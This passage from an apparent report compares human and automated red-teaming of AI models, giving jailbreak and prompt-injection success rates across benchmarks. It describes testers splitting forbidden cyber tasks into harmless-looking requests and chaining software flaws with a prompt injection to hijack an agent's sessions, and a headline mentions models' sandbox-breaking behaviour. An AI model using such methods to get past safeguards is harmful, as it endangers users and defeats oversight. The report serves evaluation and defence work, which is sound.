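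This made the Institute an unusually well-informed author of attacks, but it was also helping to build the defence. By the end, attacks that evaded the whole system required sophisticated methods, and developing them set off many warnings. An ordinary attacker would probably have been banned before succeeding, so the Institute's success overstates what such a person could do. The arrangement was voluntary, and OpenAI decided what to share. OpenAI also published this account of the work, which includes the Institute's view that the safeguards had become substantially stronger.

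The developer may also decide what counts as a success. Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks of Fable 5.1. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and found that one involved only permitted work. In the other ten, the testers had split a forbidden task into harmless-looking requests. Six of these produced no working exploit, and the other four produced one only with help from a weaker model. Anthropic therefore reported that the testers had obtained no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. Counting only exploits obtained without another model is a reasonable way to measure what Fable 5.1 contributes, especially if weaker models could do the same work unaided, as Anthropic expects. But real attackers can use two models, and if the rule had allowed this, four of the attempts would have counted as successes.

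SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have broken Fable 5 shortly after its launch and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. Ahmad and colleagues want people outside the developer to set the thresholds for red-team findings, which would help settle such disputes before testing starts.

Developers still bring in outside testers before release. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the UK Institute, Frontier Design and METR tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Anthropic itself says that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as those of Fable 5.1.

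### Do human and automated results agree?

Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 gives the fullest set of human and automated results on the same models. Gray Swan chose the 1,804 contest attacks from its public competitions because they worked on many models. Anthropic reports results only for models that were not targets in those competitions, which avoids bias against the models used to select the attacks. Professional red-teamers wrote the browser attacks and first tested them on Claude Opus 4.7.

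The table shows attack success rates with extended reasoning but without Anthropic's special protections against prompt injection. The contest figures count an attack as successful if it succeeds within 15 attempts, while the other figures give the share of all attempts that succeeded. Sonnet 5's contest figure comes from an earlier version of the benchmark, as quoted by Schneier on Security.

| Claude model | Contest attacks (people) | Browser attacks (people) | Shade, computer use | Shade, coding | Stronger Shade, coding |
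|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | 2.64% | 0.07% | 9.26% | 56.87% |
| Opus 5 | 4.8% | 2.09% | 0.18% | 2.68% | 90.93% |
| Fable 5 | 6.5% | 6.04% | 2.50% | 9.70% | 86.87% |
| Sonnet 5 | 5.9% (July) | 0.28% | 2.25% | 0.30% | 19.47% |

The best-performing model varies between tests, and whether the attacks are human or automated does not fully explain the differences. Fable 5.1 does best against the contest attacks and against Shade in computer-use tasks, followed in both cases by Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and then Fable 5. Sonnet 5 does best against the professionals' browser attacks and against both versions of Shade in coding. Opus 5 comes second against the older version of Shade and last against the stronger one. Some of these gaps are tiny. In computer use, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 differ by three successful attacks in 2,800 attempts each.

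The older Shade's ranking of the four models in coding mostly reflects how often a classifier replaced them with Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 answered none of the requests sent to Sonnet 5, 57% of those sent to Opus 5, 95% of those sent to Fable 5.1 and 99% of those sent to Fable 5. The attack success rates rise in the same order.

The fallback allows one fairly close comparison. When Opus 4.8 stood in for Fable 5.1, the saved contest attacks beat it once in 1,653 runs (0.06%), while the older Shade succeeded 9.77% of the time. Most of the contest runs that fell back were also coding tasks. Shade's rate was about 160 times higher, but Gray Swan had trained it on the same 40 scenarios, against earlier Claude models. The contest attacks were fixed and may have been written for quite different targets. The gap therefore reflects how the attacks were prepared at least as much as who wrote them.

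The browser attacks, which people wrote, show a similar effect. Opus 4.8 took over in about 120 of the 1,100 attempts on Fable 5.1, and 20 of those (about 17%) succeeded. Fable 5.1 handled about 920 itself, and 8 of those (less than 1%) succeeded. The professionals had developed the attacks on Opus 4.7, the model just before Opus 4.8, so a shared weakness could explain much of the difference. The attempts that triggered the classifier, and so went to Opus 4.8, may also have involved more dangerous scenarios.

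Like Claude, Google's recent models generally resist saved contest attacks far better than they resist the cooperating model attackers tested by Kurakin and colleagues. OpenAI's models looked less robust against the human attacks than against GPT-Red's. This difference is what one would expect if preparation matters more than whether a human wrote the attacks, because OpenAI had trained those models on GPT-Red's attacks, whereas Gray Swan had trained Shade to beat Claude.

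Jailbreak results can seem contradictory when tests define success differently. More than 1,000 hours of testing found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, that is, no single method that works across many forbidden tasks. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* obtained 702 confirmed harmful replies from Fable 5, and its most effective search succeeded on 6.1% of goals. These results can both be true because the automated attacker needed only one harmful reply per goal and could use a different attack each time.

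On cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5.1, people and models did agree. Neither Trajectory Labs nor Shade obtained a working exploit from the model alone.

Reflection's tests of Beam show how much a fixed attack can miss. One injection, the same for every model, succeeded 3.1% of the time on one benchmark and 3.6% on another. A short protective prompt cut these rates to 0.3% and zero. Shade's individual attempts also rarely succeeded, but with up to 200 tries, Shade found a working attack in most scenarios in several areas, including prompt injection. The share of scenarios with a working attack matters more for an open-weight model, because attackers can run it on their own computers and retry as often as they like without being banned.

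Beam also faced human attackers in Gray Swan's recurring contest, which ran six times between late 2025 and August 2026. Repeating the contest keeps the attacks current. Opus 5's failure rate within 15 attempts rose from 2.0% in July to 4.8% in September, after Gray Swan added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, although Anthropic also changed the test to include fallbacks. Gray Swan trains Shade partly on attacks from its public competitions, so the contest and Shade are not independent checks on each other. Both may miss a weakness that no contestant tried to exploit.

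### Combining people and models

Shade follows a common workflow in which people find new kinds of attack and a model produces more examples of each. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) argues that people help find varied problems and models can produce examples on a larger scale.

Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI used this workflow for DALL-E 3, its image generator. Human testers found weaknesses involving misinformation, sexual content and self-harm. GPT-4 then wrote many more prompts based on theirs, and a GPT-4 classifier helped to check that the system refused or rewrote the forbidden prompts. The larger set covers only the problems the testers found, and its wording reflects GPT-4's typical phrasing. If GPT-4 also misjudges some kinds of harm, using it as the judge will hide the error.

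A developer can also have models search for attacks and people check the results. Reflection's staff used a list of 19 attack families to guide their testing, widened the range in some areas with automated attackers, and reviewed the apparent violations by hand. Human review removes false positives and applies the company's own idea of harm, but it doesn't uncover attacks that the model never wrote.

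OpenAI used universal jailbreaks found by automated search to strengthen the safeguards around GPT-5.6. For GPT-6 Astra, it replayed jailbreaks from earlier testing and ran new searches with its latest automated attackers. The replays can show whether old problems have returned, but they reflect the preferences of whoever found those problems. The new searches can find problems that earlier testing missed, but only those within reach of OpenAI's own attacking models.

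Experts can also use a model as an assistant. In 2025 the US institute, CAISI, found two software flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. The team at first thought the product's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. It then combined the flaws with a prompt injection and could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI reports that CAISI used ChatGPT Agent to help find the flaws, and that the company fixed them within one business day. In this workflow the experts decide where to look and the model speeds up the search, but when the model is also the target, it may miss some of its own weaknesses.
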